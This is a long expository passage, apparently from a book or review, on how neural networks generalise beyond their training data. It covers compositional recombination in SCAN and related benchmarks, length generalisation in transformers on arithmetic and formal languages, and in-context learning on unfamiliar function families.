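How often a concept appears in the training data matters, as well as whether it appears at all. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) counted the appearances of test concepts in the training data and compared these counts with performance. For CLIP models, they used four training sets ranging from about 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs, and 17 classification tests covering subjects such as birds, food, cars and aircraft.

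"No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" concludes that the frequency of a concept in the training data determines zero-shot performance, and that steady improvement takes exponentially more data. Under this rule, if going from 100 examples of a concept to 1,000 adds ten points of accuracy, the next ten points require 10,000 examples. Difficulty could explain some of the relation, since a rare type of aircraft may also be hard to distinguish from other types. Even so, the finding makes "zero-shot" a misleading name for evidence of extrapolation, because a model that has not trained on a particular bird test can still have seen thousands of captioned photographs of the same species.

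### A wider distribution and a better rule

The fourth premise is largely correct for drawings, which CLIP recognised well mainly because its training data contained them. Radford and colleagues had suspected something similar from CLIP's performance on MNIST. CLIP classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a simple linear classifier trained on their pixels, and its training data contained almost no similar images. They described CLIP as an attempt to get round brittle generalisation by making all data "effectively in-distribution".

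Including a style in the training data still falls far short of including every test image. CLIP kept most of its advantage on sketches when it was trained without the closest matches to the test images, which suggests that it could use what it had learned from less similar drawings and from photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether CLIP could recognise a sketch of a dog if its training data had sketches of cats and photographs of dogs but no sketches of dogs.

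Their mixing experiments give clearer evidence that broad data also improve the learned features. When they added renditions to training sets with different numbers of natural images, the models with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. The networks had therefore learned something from natural images that carried over to renditions, though they learned more about renditions from a small number of them than from a much larger number of natural images. Even with no renditions added, the accuracy of 17.8% on renditions is far above chance for hundreds of classes. Some of that accuracy may come from renditions that the filter missed, since at its estimated precision of 98% about a million of the 57 million images could be something other than natural images.

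## New combinations of familiar parts

A network trained only on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs has had examples of sketches and of dogs, but none of dog sketches. Researchers call success on such new combinations compositional generalisation.

New combinations matter to the dispute because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten shapes, ten colours and ten sizes are only 30 values, but they make 1,000 objects. Suppose each object's price is the sum of separate amounts for its shape, colour and size. A learner that uses this rule can work out all 1,000 prices from 28 examples: one starting object and the 27 objects that differ from it in a single property. A fourth property with ten values would raise the number of objects to 10,000, but this learner would need only nine more examples. A learner that stores every price separately would need all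 10,000.

### The challenge from Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were poor models of the mind because they lacked the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", because both sentences join the same parts by the same rule. A device that only associates inputs with outputs could learn one sentence without the other.

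The psychologist Gary Marcus made the objection more concrete in 1998 with networks that learned to copy. Suppose a network has one input and one output for each binary digit, and trains only on even numbers, which end in 0. The last output should always be 0 during training, so the trained network copies 1111 as 1110. The weights from the last input also never change, because that input is always 0, as in the linear regression where one direction was missing from the data. People who see a few even numbers copied can easily copy an odd one.

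### SCAN

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the objection on recurrent networks, then the leading method in machine translation. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs 20,910 short commands with sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs on several splits of the commands into training and test sets.

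| Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training showed only alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training showed only alone | 1.2% |

The random split also required new combinations, and a network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the others right. The last two rows differ because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks saw it in context, whereas JUMP occurred only in the answer to the single word "jump". In the network's internal representations, "run" was close to "look", with a similarity of 0.73 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, while the command nearest to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15.

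The training data don't establish whether "jump" combines in the same way as "walk", so a learner needs a bias towards treating a new verb like the old ones. Lake and Baroni suspected that people have this bias, but allowed that the test might be too opaque for a network, so they added some combined commands with "jump" to the training set. With 8 of them, accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. The networks could learn to combine the new verb, but they needed dozens of examples of something a person would accept at once. Even when they succeeded, they did not seem to be following a rule. One network that had mastered most of the "turn left" commands handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

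Follow-up studies mostly confirmed the failure. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) held out new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", and reached the same conclusion. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a later comparison in which convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalisation it was designed to test, and that models which did well on it did not necessarily do well at translating the actions back into commands.

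### Learning to combine from many small languages

One remedy Lake and Baroni had suggested was to train a network on many learning problems governed by similar rules, so that it would learn the shared rules. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. In a successful version published in 2023, they trained a transformer on a long series of small artificial languages whose words kept changing meaning. For each language, the transformer received a few worked examples and then had to interpret new combinations of the same words. Memorising a word's meaning didn't help, because the word would mean something else in the next language. The trained network combined newly introduced words about as systematically as people did in the same kind of test.

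A sceptic could fairly object that the training languages supplied the skill. Each rewarded combining words by rule, and the test languages were of the same kind, so the network was generalising within its training distribution of languages. This fits Sutton's view that researchers deserve the credit. The result also limits what Fodor's argument can show, because the network was an ordinary transformer with no built-in rules for combining words. Gradient descent found a procedure that worked for new assignments of meanings once the training data rewarded it.

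### When combination provably works

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, asked what would guarantee success. They describe data as the result of two steps. A function φ_k turns the properties z_k of each part into an intermediate result, and a composition function C joins the results:

f(z) = C( φ_1(z_1), …, φ_K(z_K) )

In their main example, the parts are two small shapes called sprites. Each φ draws one sprite on its own canvas, and C lays one canvas over the other. Apart from some technical assumptions about smoothness and a common starting point, their theorem has three conditions:

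1. The model uses the same composition function C as the process that produced the data.
2. Every value of every part occurs somewhere in training.
3. The training examples that contain a given value together reveal all of it.

When these conditions hold, any model that fits the training distribution exactly is also right about every new combination. The third condition matters when one sprite can hide another. If the two sprites always appear in nearly the same place, part of the one behind stays hidden however much data there is. The training data has to include the front sprite in enough different positions that every pixel of the back sprite is visible at least once.

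The proof is easiest when C adds the two images. Changing the first sprite while the second stays fixed shows how the first sprite's contribution changes with its properties. Adding up these changes gives the whole contribution, apart from a constant that we can find from a known starting point.

An experiment showed how much the first condition contributes. In training, at least one of the two sprites was always a fixed basic shape, while the other varied freely. An ordinary network reached an R² of 0.948 on the kind of combinations it had trained on, but −0.500 over all combinations, which is worse than always returning the average image. A network with C built in reached 0.957 on the first measure and 0.951 on the second. As with the graph networks that had a built-in minimum, the designer supplied the step that was hard to learn. The theorem covers every exact fit, so its guarantee does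 not depend on which one gradient descent finds.

### Ordinary networks with enough variety

Other researchers left C out and varied the training data instead. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built families of artificial tasks from M modules, each a matrix of weights. Each task is defined by a small network whose first layer is a weighted sum of up to K of these matrices, and whose outputs are the correct answers. They trained an ordinary ReLU network, with nothing in its design to separate the modules, to compute the answer from an input and a description of the task.

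With 16 modules and up to three per task, the R² on tasks held out from training was between 0.95 and 1.00 across six ways of describing a task. It was 0.97 when the only description was a few worked examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better, although extra weights make it easier to memorise the training tasks. Redhardt and colleagues prove that, for a given accuracy, a network can represent all the tasks with a number of units proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorising every task separately would take exponentially many. They suspect that a preference for simple solutions leads gradient descent to the compact one, but they could not prove it.

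The training tasks also had to be connected, meaning that no group of modules appeared only with other members of the same group. In the pricing example, suppose that circles and squares are always red or green in training, and triangles and stars are always blue or yellow. Adding 5 to the amounts for circles and squares, and subtracting 5 from the amounts for red and green, leaves every training price unchanged but lowers the predicted price of a red triangle by 5. Every shape and colour is familiar, but the data do not determine the price of a shape from one group in a colour from the other. When Redhardt and colleagues broke this condition, or left some modules very rare, the networks did worse on new combinations.

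In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, to draw circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. Of the eight combinations, the training data included only the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one property. The models learned these four first, then the combinations that differ in two properties, and finally the small blue triangle, which differs in all three. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first perfect compositional generalisation on an image task, though the task was artificial.

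The ability to draw the new combinations appeared suddenly. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to the way accuracy multiplies, since a picture is right only if its shape, colour and size are all right. If each is right half the time, the product is 12.5%, and if each is right 90% of the time, it is 73%. Part of the suddenness therefore comes from the measure, because the three separate scores may each improve smoothly. Combinations with rare properties took considerably more training.

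### Familiar, recombined and new motion

Physical scenes allow a direct comparison of new combinations with new values. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models to continue videos of simple moving objects. (This is a different group from the one that found drift towards a constant answer.) A simulator supplied the correct continuation.

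For a ball moving at constant speed, the largest model trained on all three types of simple motion had an average speed error of 0.012 within the training range. Measuring the speed from a perfect video gave an error of 0.010. With speeds or sizes outside the range, the model's error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos.

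The result was different for new combinations of objects. Each video showed a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, falling and colliding. The researchers kept ten of the 70 possible sets of four kinds for testing. People then judged whether the generated videos broke physical laws.

| Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
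|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The six combinations in the smallest set already covered every pair of object kinds, so seeing every pair was not enough. The larger sets also contained more videos, which makes it hard to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the two separately for image recognition and found that variety mattered, not quantity. CLIP and another large pre-trained image model did better than chance on the new combinations in that study but were far from perfect.

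Kang and colleagues conclude that their models imitate the closest training example and have not learned general laws. In one experiment, the models trained only on fast balls moving in either direction. When given a slow ball moving right, they sometimes reversed its direction, apparently because a fast ball moving left was the nearest match. In another, every ball in training was red and every square was blue. In all 1,400 tests, blue balls turned into squares and red squares into balls straight after the opening frames. The two training combinations are not connected in Redhardt and colleagues' sense, since neither colour appears with both shapes. A rule that keeps the shape and a rule that derives it from the colour fit the training videos equally well, and the models learned the second.

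Some of the weakness may come from the way these models produce all frames of a video together. *ViDecide* (2026) compared this method with producing the frames in order, using puzzles whose solutions are shown in the video. The models were trained on FlowFree, a board puzzle, and on Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes into place, with up to three boxes. Models that produced all frames together solved almost none of the larger puzzles, while models that worked frame by frame solved between 32% and 51%. Puzzle moves are discrete, so the result may not carry over to continuous quantities such as the speed of a ball. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) tested a recent video model on physical interactions such as pouring water and moving cloth, and found that it still performed consistently worse under unfamiliar conditions.

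### Rules that appear long after an exact fit

A network may fit its training data exactly by memorising it and learn the underlying rule only after much more training, which researchers call grokking. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, using artificial facts such as "Ada's boss is Ben" and "Ben's city is Rome". Together, these facts imply that the city of Ada's boss is Rome. The transformer had to complete sentences like "The city of Ada's boss is" without first writing "Ben".

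The training set contained every individual fact and many two-step conclusions, but the conclusions followed from only 95% of the facts. Training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 training steps, but at that point the network got at most 9.2% of new conclusions from those facts right. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of them right. Its accuracy on conclusions from the other 5% of facts, which it had seen only individually, was still zero after 2 million steps.

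Wang and colleagues explain the late improvement by how much each solution has to store. The training data in this run contained 7.2 two-step conclusions per fact, so memorising everything takes 8.2 entries per fact, while looking up one fact and then the other takes at most two copies of each fact. The network learns the memorising solution first, but both the implicit bias of training and weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights, favour the more compact one. Consistent with this explanation, the network learned the two-step rule sooner when they raised the share of conclusions in the data or strengthened the penalty. A larger data set with the same share made no difference.

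The same two-copy arrangement explains the failure on the remaining facts. By replacing activity inside the network and watching how the answer changed, the researchers traced the computation through its eight layers:

1. The lower layers look up the first fact and arrive at "Ben".
2. The upper layers look up the second fact, which starts from "Ben", and arrive at "Rome".
3. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact they look up.
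4. Training creates that copy only for facts that occur as the second step of some training example.

The network stores a fact it has seen only on its own in the lower layers, where the second step cannot use it. A model that wrote down "Ben" before continuing would avoid this problem, because the name would re-enter at the first layer.

When the task was to tell which of two people is older, the network looked up both ages in the lower layers at the same time and compared them higher up, so it did not need the second copy of the facts. After extended training, it also compared people correctly when their ages had appeared in training only as single facts. Comparison and two-step reasoning seem equally hard, but they had opposite results because of where the architecture stores facts. Sharing weights between layers lets both reasoning steps use one copy, and in Wang and colleagues' tests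 a version of this improved two-step reasoning about the remaining facts.

However, a late jump in accuracy does not prove that a network has learned a general rule. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers that share weights between layers can grok without reasoning through such a circuit, and can acquire the circuit without grokking.

### Symbols from varied data

Marcus held that abstract rules need symbols, meaning internal signs that stand for a role regardless of what fills it. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, looked for such signs in small networks. Each problem gave three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and the network had to complete the pattern. For example, if the problem was "cat dog dog, sun tree", the network should answer "tree".

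To detect a symbol, the researchers recorded the average activity at the third token under each pattern. They then subtracted one average from a network's activity, added the other, and checked whether the answer switched to the one the other pattern requires. If the answer switches, the network must carry a signal for the pattern that does not depend on the particular tokens. The table shows how often the answer switched.

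| What varied | Least variety | Most variety |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Tokens that always play the same role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

With 200 examples, the networks also failed on new problems, so it is unsurprising that they lacked symbols. With 100 tokens and two patterns, they solved new problems by another method, which relied on statistics of individual tokens. Training them well beyond that point eventually raised the switching rate sharply, much as in grokking. Weight decay cannot explain this rise because these networks were trained without it.

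The difference showed up in behaviour when training confined each token to one role, A or B, and the test reversed the roles. Networks with 100 tokens failed, while those with a large vocabulary succeeded even in the most extreme case, where every token in the test had a role it had never had in training.

Simple networks without attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer relate tokens to one another, showed the same pattern, though they took about twice as many steps to learn the task. This makes it harder to attribute the symbols to the transformer's design. Li and Webb caution that, of the components others have found in LLMs, their networks reproduce only those that infer a pattern and not those that apply it.

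### Whether recombination goes beyond the distribution

A combination that could never appear in training is, by definition, outside the support of the training distribution. It can also lie outside the convex hull of the training points. For example, with two yes-or-no properties, the training points (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) form a triangle that does not contain (1,1). Networks that succeeded at recombination are therefore counterexamples to the claim that gradient descent can never lead to correct answers outside the support of the data. Their success also weakens Sutton's complaint, since memorising would have fitted the training data just as well.

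A sceptic can widen the definition of what the data covers to include everything assembled from familiar parts. In the prices example, the sceptic's claim would then no longer apply to 972 objects that the learner never saw. It would apply only to new parts, such as speeds outside the training range, where evidence from the video models supports it well.

Even under the wider definition, a part can be familiar in one role and unfamiliar in another. "Jump" was familiar as a command by itself, and the remaining 5% of facts were familiar as single facts, but the models could not use either in the combinations tested. In artificial data, an experimenter can list the parts and check which roles and combinations occur. Nobody has such a list for photographs or internet text, so the coverage conditions explain successes and failures in the laboratory better than they predict them elsewhere.

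## Longer inputs than any seen in training

Length generalisation is success on inputs longer than any seen in training. Unfamiliar inputs are easier to identify in arithmetic than in photographs, because the digits of a number can be counted. If the longest numbers in a training set have 20 digits, a sum of 21-digit numbers lies outside the support of the training distribution, and a computer can produce thousands of such sums with their correct answers. Testing on longer numbers also helps to show whether a model has learned an algorithm for addition or only fitted the training examples. Adding column by column works for numbers of any size, whereas a function that only fits sums of up to 20 digits can give any answer at 21. The recurrent networks that Lake and Baroni tested on SCAN showed little length generalisation.

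### Attention and position

A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for every token. In each layer, attention lets a token collect information from the tokens before it. Token i computes a score a_ij for each token j up to and including itself. It then takes an average of their vectors, in which token j has the weight

exp(a_ij) / Σ_k exp(a_ik)

An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so designers usually add information about position. An absolute encoding adds a different learned vector to the token at each position. A relative encoding adjusts the score according to the distance between two tokens. Some transformers have no position encoding and rely on later tokens having more tokens to attend to.

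Longer inputs can disrupt this mechanism in two ways. If no training example reaches 64 tokens, training never updates the learned vector for position 64, which keeps its random starting value. Attention can also be diluted across more tokens. Suppose the one relevant token has a score of 5 and all the others have 0. Since e^5 is about 148, the relevant token gets 88% of the weight among 20 others but only 7% among 2,000.

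### Lining up the digits

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, trained transformers to add numbers written with the units first, so that each carry comes before the digit that depends on it. If both numbers have n digits, matching digits are n + 1 positions apart, counting the plus sign between the numbers. Training on up to 20 digits therefore covers distances up to 21 and positions up to 63, but adding 21-digit numbers involves a distance of 22 and an answer that can extend to position 66. A network that adds any pair of digits correctly could still fail on these longer numbers by picking the wrong pair.

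McLeish and colleagues gave each digit an encoding of its place within its own number, called an Abacus embedding. The units digits of both numbers in a problem and of the answer share one encoding, the tens digits share another, and so on. During training, the position count started at a random value between 1 and 100, so that short numbers also trained the encodings used for long numbers.

Each model trained for one day on a single graphics processor, adding numbers of up to 20 digits. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. On longer numbers, up to 100 digits, a standard transformer with Abacus embeddings reached 92.9% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when the researchers also ran the same block of layers twice and fed the input in again at every layer. Five models of this kind were still at least 95% accurate at 120 digits. The trained position encodings ended at about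 that length, because the position count started at 101 at most, which put the last digit of a 20-digit number at position 120.

Every encoding in the longer sums had therefore appeared in training, but never all of them in one number. Sutton could fairly credit the researchers with aligning the digits. But the model learned the rule for carrying from the examples, and the rule worked on sums with five times as many columns as any example.

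Abacus embeddings are a remedy specific to digits. McLeish and colleagues also trained models to sort lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. In tests, accuracy with Abacus embeddings was 68.6% on numbers of up to 30 digits but 9.7% on lists of up to 30 numbers. Chance can also affect results. An earlier group's addition models, which used a different encoding, were either nearly perfect at 100 digits or always wrong at 90, depending on the random seed.

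### Which tasks carry over

Making models larger does not solve the problem by itself. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, cite a 2021 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights were trained on 15-digit addition. None could add 20-digit numbers. In 2022, Anil and colleagues found that language models trained further on reasoning problems also did badly on problems longer than those in the training data.

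Grégoire Delétang and colleagues compared neural architectures in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), using a hierarchy that ranks tasks on strings of symbols by the machine they require. Tasks at the lowest rank need only a fixed number of internal states. Tasks at the next rank, such as matching nested brackets, need a stack, which is a memory where only the top item is accessible. Higher ranks need a tape that the machine can write on and reread. The study found that neural architectures also form a hierarchy on such tasks, and that adding a stack or tape to a network let it solve tasks of a higher rank. The tests only went up to a maximum length, so they could not establish that any network works at every length.

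Transformers fit this ranking badly. A machine with two states can decide whether a string contains an even number of a's, but the task has long been difficult for transformers. If attention averages over n tokens, changing an a to another letter moves the average by only 1/n but must flip the answer. The longer the input, the more sensitive the rest of the network has to be to small changes in that average.

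In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed the RASP-L conjecture, which says that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a simple RASP-L program solves. RASP is a programming language whose instructions imitate what attention can do, and RASP-L is a version that restricts the use of positions. The idea is that training finds the short program that works at all lengths, much as some networks find the lowest-degree fit.

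Addition illustrates the conjecture. When the units are written first, each digit of the answer depends on two digits and a carry. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the numbers, since 4999 + 5000 is 9999 but 4999 + 5001 is 10000. A program for addition in the usual order is therefore more complex, and transformers generalise worse when numbers are written that way.

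### A theorem about an ideal learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the conjecture into a theorem. Their learner produces one transformer for each length n:

1. It looks at every possible input of up to n/2 tokens.
2. It considers only transformers that fit all of these inputs exactly.
3. Among those, it picks one whose penalty is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

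The penalty grows with the number of layers, the numerical precision and the size of the weights, and it discourages attention between distant positions. Suppose one fixed algorithm computes the right answer at every length and uses positions only to look back a limited distance or to follow a repeating pattern, such as odd and even places. The theorem then guarantees that, for large enough n, the learner's choice is right on all inputs of up to n tokens, twice the length it was fitted on.

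In outline, the proof works by elimination. The penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong one makes a mistake on some input of finite length, so training eventually rules it out.

The theorem covers every task solvable in C-RASP, a programming language based on counting. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets balance by verifying that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the two counts are equal at the end. The theorem covers copying a string if no symbol occurs twice, because the network can find the current symbol in the original and output the one that follows it. This method fails on "abac" because a is followed by b the first time and by c the second.

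Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm of the permitted kind can copy arbitrary strings or add arbitrarily long numbers. Such an algorithm can carry only about log N bits from the first N symbols to the rest of the input, while copying needs all N symbols. A transformer can represent these tasks at any given length. But as *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains, longer inputs then require a larger model or larger weights, and a learner biased toward simple solutions will probably not find the ones that work. The theorem covers only transformers with absolute positional encodings or none, so it is consistent with the success of Abacus embeddings on addition.

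The theory also predicted the results of ordinary training. Huang and colleagues trained transformers with a variant of Adam on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages, they had found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none existed for the other four. The transformers generalised to the longer inputs for the 13 languages with programs but not for the other four. However, the researchers chose the training settings by performance on inputs of up to 100 tokens, so examples longer than 50 tokens did influence the result.

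These experiments matter because the theorem does not apply to SGD. With only two symbols there are about 2 × 10^15 strings of up to 50 tokens, so no training run can include them all. The loss used in SGD also has no such penalty, and SGD would not necessarily minimise the penalty if it were added. Huang and colleagues argue that standard starting weights keep one part of the penalty small, but they leave SGD's behaviour as an open problem. The theorem also gives no figure for how large n has to be.

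### How long the training inputs must be

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first quantitative bounds on length generalisation for transformers, with one or two layers. They show that a short input can stand in for a long one. For example, if the answer depends only on the proportions of the symbols, six a's and four b's can represent a string of 600,000 a's and 400,000 b's. Two transformers that agree on all short strings must then nearly agree on the long ones.

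For one layer, the sufficient training length grows as the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error quadruples the length. It also grows as the sixth power of the number of different symbols. These are upper limits, so shorter inputs may be enough. In experiments on tasks of this kind, the error levelled off as the test inputs got longer, and training on longer inputs lowered that level.

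For more general transformers, no formula can exist. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) had found a bound for a restricted class of two-layer C-RASP programs. Yang and colleagues prove that for C-RASP programs in general, even with two layers, no computer program can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of the target program. The argument starts from polynomial equations in whole numbers:

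1. For any such equation, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if it encodes a solution.
2. A second program rejects every string. The two programs differ only if the equation has a solution.
3. If a sufficient length were computable, one could check all strings up to that length and learn whether a solution exists.
4. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no procedure can decide this for every equation.

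The result changes if the transformer also rounds numbers inside attention to a fixed precision. A sufficient length is then computable, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the model. For example, a program that accepts strings with at least 2^20 a's is short, because the number takes only about 20 bits to write down, but only strings of more than a million symbols distinguish it from a program that rejects everything. Yang and colleagues left open whether a small number of examples might be enough, but *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) proves that the number needed is also exponential.

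These worst cases do not show that training will fail. If the true rule is to reject everything, a learner that prefers simple programs may find it from very short strings. Yang and colleagues suggest that the need for very long inputs may explain why trained transformers do well only up to a certain input length. In the experiments they cite, transformers trained on up to 40 tokens generalised to inputs of as many as 500, but performance always dropped eventually as inputs grew longer.

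With a limited budget, it can be better to train on fewer but longer strings. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied fixed-precision transformers without position encodings. As such a transformer reads a string, its internal state passes through a limited number of changes and never returns to an earlier state. A difference between the learned transformer and the correct one may appear only after C such changes. If the strings are random and use s different symbols, each new symbol brings the next change with a probability of at least 1/s. With N training strings of up to K symbols, the error rate on longer strings is at most

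(s / (s − 1)) · B / (N · a)

Here B depends on the sizes of the two transformers and the desired confidence, and a is the probability of at least C successes in K attempts that each succeed with probability 1/s. If s = 2 and C = 15, a is 1 in 32,768 at K = 15 and 57% at K = 30, so doubling the length improves the bound as much as collecting almost 19,000 times as many strings. Doubling the length again reduces the bound by less than half, because a is already above one half. The C in the proof can be much larger than 15. Henry and colleagues report that their experiments support the predicted advantage of longer strings, but their theorem assumes guess-and-check or a similar idealised learner instead of SGD.

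### Writing out the steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before each token it produces. Writing intermediate results in a scratchpad gives it more steps, and later steps can read those results. Izzo and colleagues note that the models Anil and colleagues tested could handle longer problems only with certain scratchpad techniques. Language models do something similar when they write out a chain of thought.

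In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) had a model multiply in written steps. For 2719 × 1349, the model first writes 2719 × 9 = 24,471. It then writes 2719 × 40 = 108,760 and the running total, 133,231, and so on. Each step resembles those in shorter problems, but a longer second number requires more steps.

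Five models trained on numbers of up to five digits averaged only 31% on products of a five-digit and a six-digit number. Most wrong answers were too short, often because the model had skipped one or more steps. Writing out the steps had made each operation familiar, but the longer problems still required more steps than any training example.

### Training on the network's own answers

Lee and colleagues then had the models produce their own longer training examples. They first trained a small transformer without position encodings on reversed sums of up to 16 digits, with correct answers. The model then answered 50,000 sums with 17 digits, and they trained it further on a mixture of the original examples and its own answers. They repeated this with 18 digits, then 19, and so on up to 100.

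| Task | Longest examples with correct answers | Later reached | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, units first | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying | 10 symbols | Over 120 symbols | None |
| Addition, usual order | 10 digits | 70 digits | Short answers removed |
| Multiplication with steps | 5 by 5 digits | 9 by 9 digits | Short answers removed, vote |
| Shortest path in a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | Vote |

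Accuracy at the lengths reached was above 98% for addition in the usual order and nearly perfect for addition with the units first, copying and multiplication. On the harder tasks, training without a filter failed because each round trained on the previous round's mistakes. If every round kept 99% of the previous round's accuracy, 43% of the initial accuracy would remain after the 84 rounds needed to go from 16 to 100 digits.

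Neither filter checks answers against the correct ones. One removes answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch. The other trains several models from different random seeds and keeps only the answers on which most of them agree. For products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, keeping only answers on which at least four of five models agreed raised the share of correct answers from 31% to 93.3%. The vote works because the models tend to make different mistakes, so it would not remove mistakes they share, such as the wrong labels on which D'Amour and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers often agreed.

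By the end, the training distribution has moved to include 100-digit sums, so the final model's ability to add 100-digit numbers is no longer length generalisation. But the correct answers supplied to the model covered only sums of up to 16 digits. Each longer answer came from a model that had not yet trained on sums of that length, so every round depended on generalising by one digit.

Lee and colleagues compare their method with dataset priming, in which researchers add a few long examples with correct answers to the training set. In their method, the models generated those answers, and people chose the filters and the order of difficulty. The order was essential for multiplication. Going straight from five-digit to six-digit numbers gave poor results, so they lengthened one of the two numbers at a time.

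## Language models on tasks unlike their training data

People usually give a language model a new task by describing it in the prompt, often with a few worked examples, instead of retraining the model. The model then continues the text. If it learns the task from the examples, with no change to its weights, researchers call this in-context learning. In that case, gradient descent has shaped only the procedure the model uses to learn from a prompt, and that procedure may work only on tasks like those in training.

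### Choosing among familiar functions

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested this with known training data in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on about a billion numerical prompts. Each prompt listed some inputs with the outputs of one hidden function, and the transformer had to predict the output for a further input. The function changed from prompt to prompt but always came from a known family.

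One experiment trained a model on a mixture of two families of linear functions with 20 inputs, a dense family in which all the inputs mattered and a sparse family in which only two did. Sixteen examples cannot determine a dense function, because it has 20 unknown weights, but they are usually enough to determine a sparse one. A good learner therefore has to identify which family the examples come from. The model trained on both families did about as well on each as a model trained on that family alone, and earlier work had found the single-family models to be close to the theoretical optimum. Models trained on only one family did badly on the other.

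Yadlowsky and colleagues trained another model on straight lines and cosine waves. It continued either kind correctly, but its predictions became erratic when the function was the sum of a line and a wave and both contributed substantially. It also failed on waves with extreme frequencies. The average frequency in training was 1, and fewer than one wave in ten million had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. They conclude that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data covers than on a general ability to extrapolate.

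The failure on sums is not very surprising, because training had rewarded the model for assuming that every hidden function was either a line or a wave. A statistician who knew this to be true would never predict a sum, whatever the examples looked like. In the later experiment by Redhardt and colleagues, a network trained on many combinations of modules could infer new combinations from worked examples alone.

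These models were tiny and were not trained on text. Yadlowsky and colleagues leave open whether the results carry over to language models, where nobody can say exactly what the task families are. They tried to train a version that took numbers as tokens, as a language model does, but could not reduce its loss significantly.

### Written reasoning on new problems

Writing out a chain of thought can turn an unfamiliar problem into a series of familiar ones. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this with models trained from scratch on strings of letters. Each problem named two operations to apply to a string, and the model had to write out the intermediate string and then the answer. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, which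 turns APPLE into PPLEA.

| Test problems | Steps and answer all correct |
|---|---|
| Pairs of operations seen in training | 100% |
| A new pair of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| A pair with one operation absent from training | 0% |
| A pair with both operations absent from training | 0% |

The two zeros are not evidence of poor reasoning. A model trained from scratch has no way to learn what an operation's name means if the operation never occurs in training, so any learner could succeed only by luck.

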